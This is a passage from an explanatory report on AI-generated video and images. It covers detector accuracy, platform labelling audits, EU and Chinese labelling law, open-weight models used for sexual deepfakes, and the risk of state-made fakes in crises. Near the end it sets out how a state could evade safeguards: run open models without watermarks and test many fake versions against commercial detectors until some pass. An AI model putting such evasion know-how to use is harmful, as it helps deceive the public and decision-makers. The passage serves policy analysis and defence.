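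General chatbots are a poor substitute for dedicated detectors. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) found in *AI Fools Itself* that three leading chatbots failed to recognise Sora videos without a visible watermark as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of prompts.

A detector's advertised accuracy can mislead because it depends on the mix of real and fake images in the test. Deshmukh and colleagues compared 36 detectors on a collection of 100 difficult images, 79 of which were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have been 79% accurate. Commercial tools generally did best, but 21 real images are too few to reliably estimate how often these tools would label a real image fake.

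### Whether anyone sees the label

Platforms can read C2PA records and watermarks and show users a label, but they often don't. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, put 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

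Some of these failures have mundane technical causes. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, explains that Meta marks its AI images in a format that Instagram reads but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently don't. That is fixable, and YouTube has since begun to label AI videos automatically (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). The audits also used undisguised files from mainstream tools, so they show how the system performs when nobody is trying to evade it.

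Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to add machine-readable marks to generated media, and professional users to disclose deepfakes. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gave older systems until December 2 to add the marks. That deadline has passed, so the requirement now covers both old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

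China's rules are older and in some ways stricter. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. They require a visible label on content that could mislead the public and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users. A provider can supply a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must keep a record.

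Compliance in the West was slow at first. A Californian law that took effect on the same day as the EU duties requires large providers to offer a public tool for recognising their own output. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked 13 companies that month and found no such tool at seven of them. Only one company's detector recognised all the test images from its own generator.

The EU has a voluntary code to help companies comply with the law, and the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories by November 18. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for providers, but Alibaba, Tencent and Lightricks, which make some of the best-known open-weight video models, were not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the law in the EU.

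Since December 2 the Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The law firm Cobalt explains that a provider breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the system has no built-in safeguards against them. The ban covers images of intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so it may not reach all of the bikini pictures that Grok made.

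### Open-weight models and sexual abuse

Watermarks and filters are weakest where users control the software. In December 2025 Kamachee and colleagues argued that a few poorly safeguarded open-weight video models had become the main tools for photorealistic sexual deepfakes. They counted how often the ten most popular families of open video models appeared in searches of Reddit forums and Civitai, a site where people share models and pictures. Stable Video Diffusion and Alibaba's Wan 2.x together made up 86% of the hits on forums for sexual AI content. Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos found on Civitai.

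This is good evidence that use is concentrated, but it doesn't fully support the larger claim. Wan also accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos on Civitai, so much of its lead there reflects its general popularity. The researchers counted all sexual content, assuming that models popular for one kind are also popular for abuse. The ten models were all open, so their shares exclude hosted services. Kamachee and colleagues added a note about Grok after its users showed how much abuse a hosted model can produce.

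The evidence that developers' choices matter is better. Stability AI trained the first versions of its image model, Stable Diffusion, on web data that included pornography. It filtered out adult material for version 2, then apparently let it back in for the next version, SDXL. Searches for sexual images on Civitai returned more than 179,000 results for version 1, 128 for version 2 and more than 300,000 for SDXL.

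Part of the 99.9% drop came from people abandoning version 2 altogether. Among the modified models that users had shared, the sexual share fell by only about half, from about 33% for version 1 (0.49 sexual models for every ordinary one) to 17% for version 2 (0.20). But some users gave up on version 2 because it was bad at sexual content, so the filter caused part of its unpopularity. That helps explain why a company might not want to use such a filter again.

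Developers of open models can also train a finished model to lose an ability. Most such methods are fragile, although one resisted up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images. None of the ten developers reported testing whether retraining would make its model produce sexual content.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that one developer's precautions can reduce misuse even when capable models are already available, because they make misuse less convenient. They compare this to online piracy, citing a study which found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although anyone determined could still find a pirated film. Inconvenience should matter at least as much for sexual deepfakes, since many of the people who make them are unskilled teenagers. The effect is limited, however, when banned models remain available elsewhere. After Civitai banned models of real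 people in May 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months.

### The case for open release

Kamachee and colleagues don't want to prohibit open models, because they think these models spread power more widely and make independent safety research possible. In a study by He and colleagues, for example, the researchers could watch a video model settle on a wrong answer only because they had access to its inner workings. Sora also became unavailable when its maker changed plans, which can't happen to an open model.

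A model trained without pornography is harder to use for sexual abuse and still useful for nearly everything else. But no filter on the training data could prevent fake footage of crises without also limiting film-makers, because a model that can generate explosions, soldiers and burning ships for a film can also generate them for a hoax.

The danger an open model adds depends on how far it trails the hosted ones. Shykula and colleagues list ratings from August 2026 based on viewers' preferences. The best of their three open models, LTX 2.3, had 1,120 points, and the best of the four commercial ones, Grok Imagine 1.0, had 1,221. On the usual Elo scale, viewers would prefer the commercial model's clip about 64% of the time. That gap is modest, and it may have narrowed since, given that the November ranking put an open-weight model in the top three.

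Open models trail closed ones by more when the aim is to deceive. Reviewers in the study by Liang and colleagues recognised 69% of the fakes from open models but only 53% of those from closed ones. Running an open model well also takes powerful hardware. Using a single data-centre chip, Shykula and colleagues needed about three minutes to generate a five-second clip with LTX 2.3 and 33 minutes with Wan 2.2. The expense would discourage casual users, but it would be trivial for an intelligence agency.

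### A single well-timed fake

Safeguards reduce harm in proportion to the misuse they prevent, even if experts can still get round them. If better filters and less accessible models prevented 90% of sexual deepfakes, nine in ten victims would be spared. Imperfect safeguards also help against routine fraud, because criminals tend to choose the cheapest method.

A state that wants to worsen a military crisis needs only one fake clip to succeed. It can run an open model on its own computers, with no prompt check, no account to suspend and no watermark unless it chooses to add one. It can also test its fakes on a commercial detector before releasing them. If the detector catches 90% of fakes, a state that makes 50 versions can expect about five to pass. Labelling laws hardly apply, since the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and a foreign agency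 would ignore it anyway.

A platform that labels a clip after two hours may still prevent most further sharing, but the label comes too late to help a leader who has to decide within minutes.

Marking real material is more promising than marking fakes because it doesn't depend on the forger's cooperation. If a government digitally signed every official address, newsrooms could immediately treat an unsigned one as suspect. This would have helped when hackers broadcast a fake address in which Putin ordered a mobilisation. Signing wouldn't help with a video of a missile launch that a bystander appears to have filmed. To check that, officials would still need radar, satellites and someone they could reach by phone.
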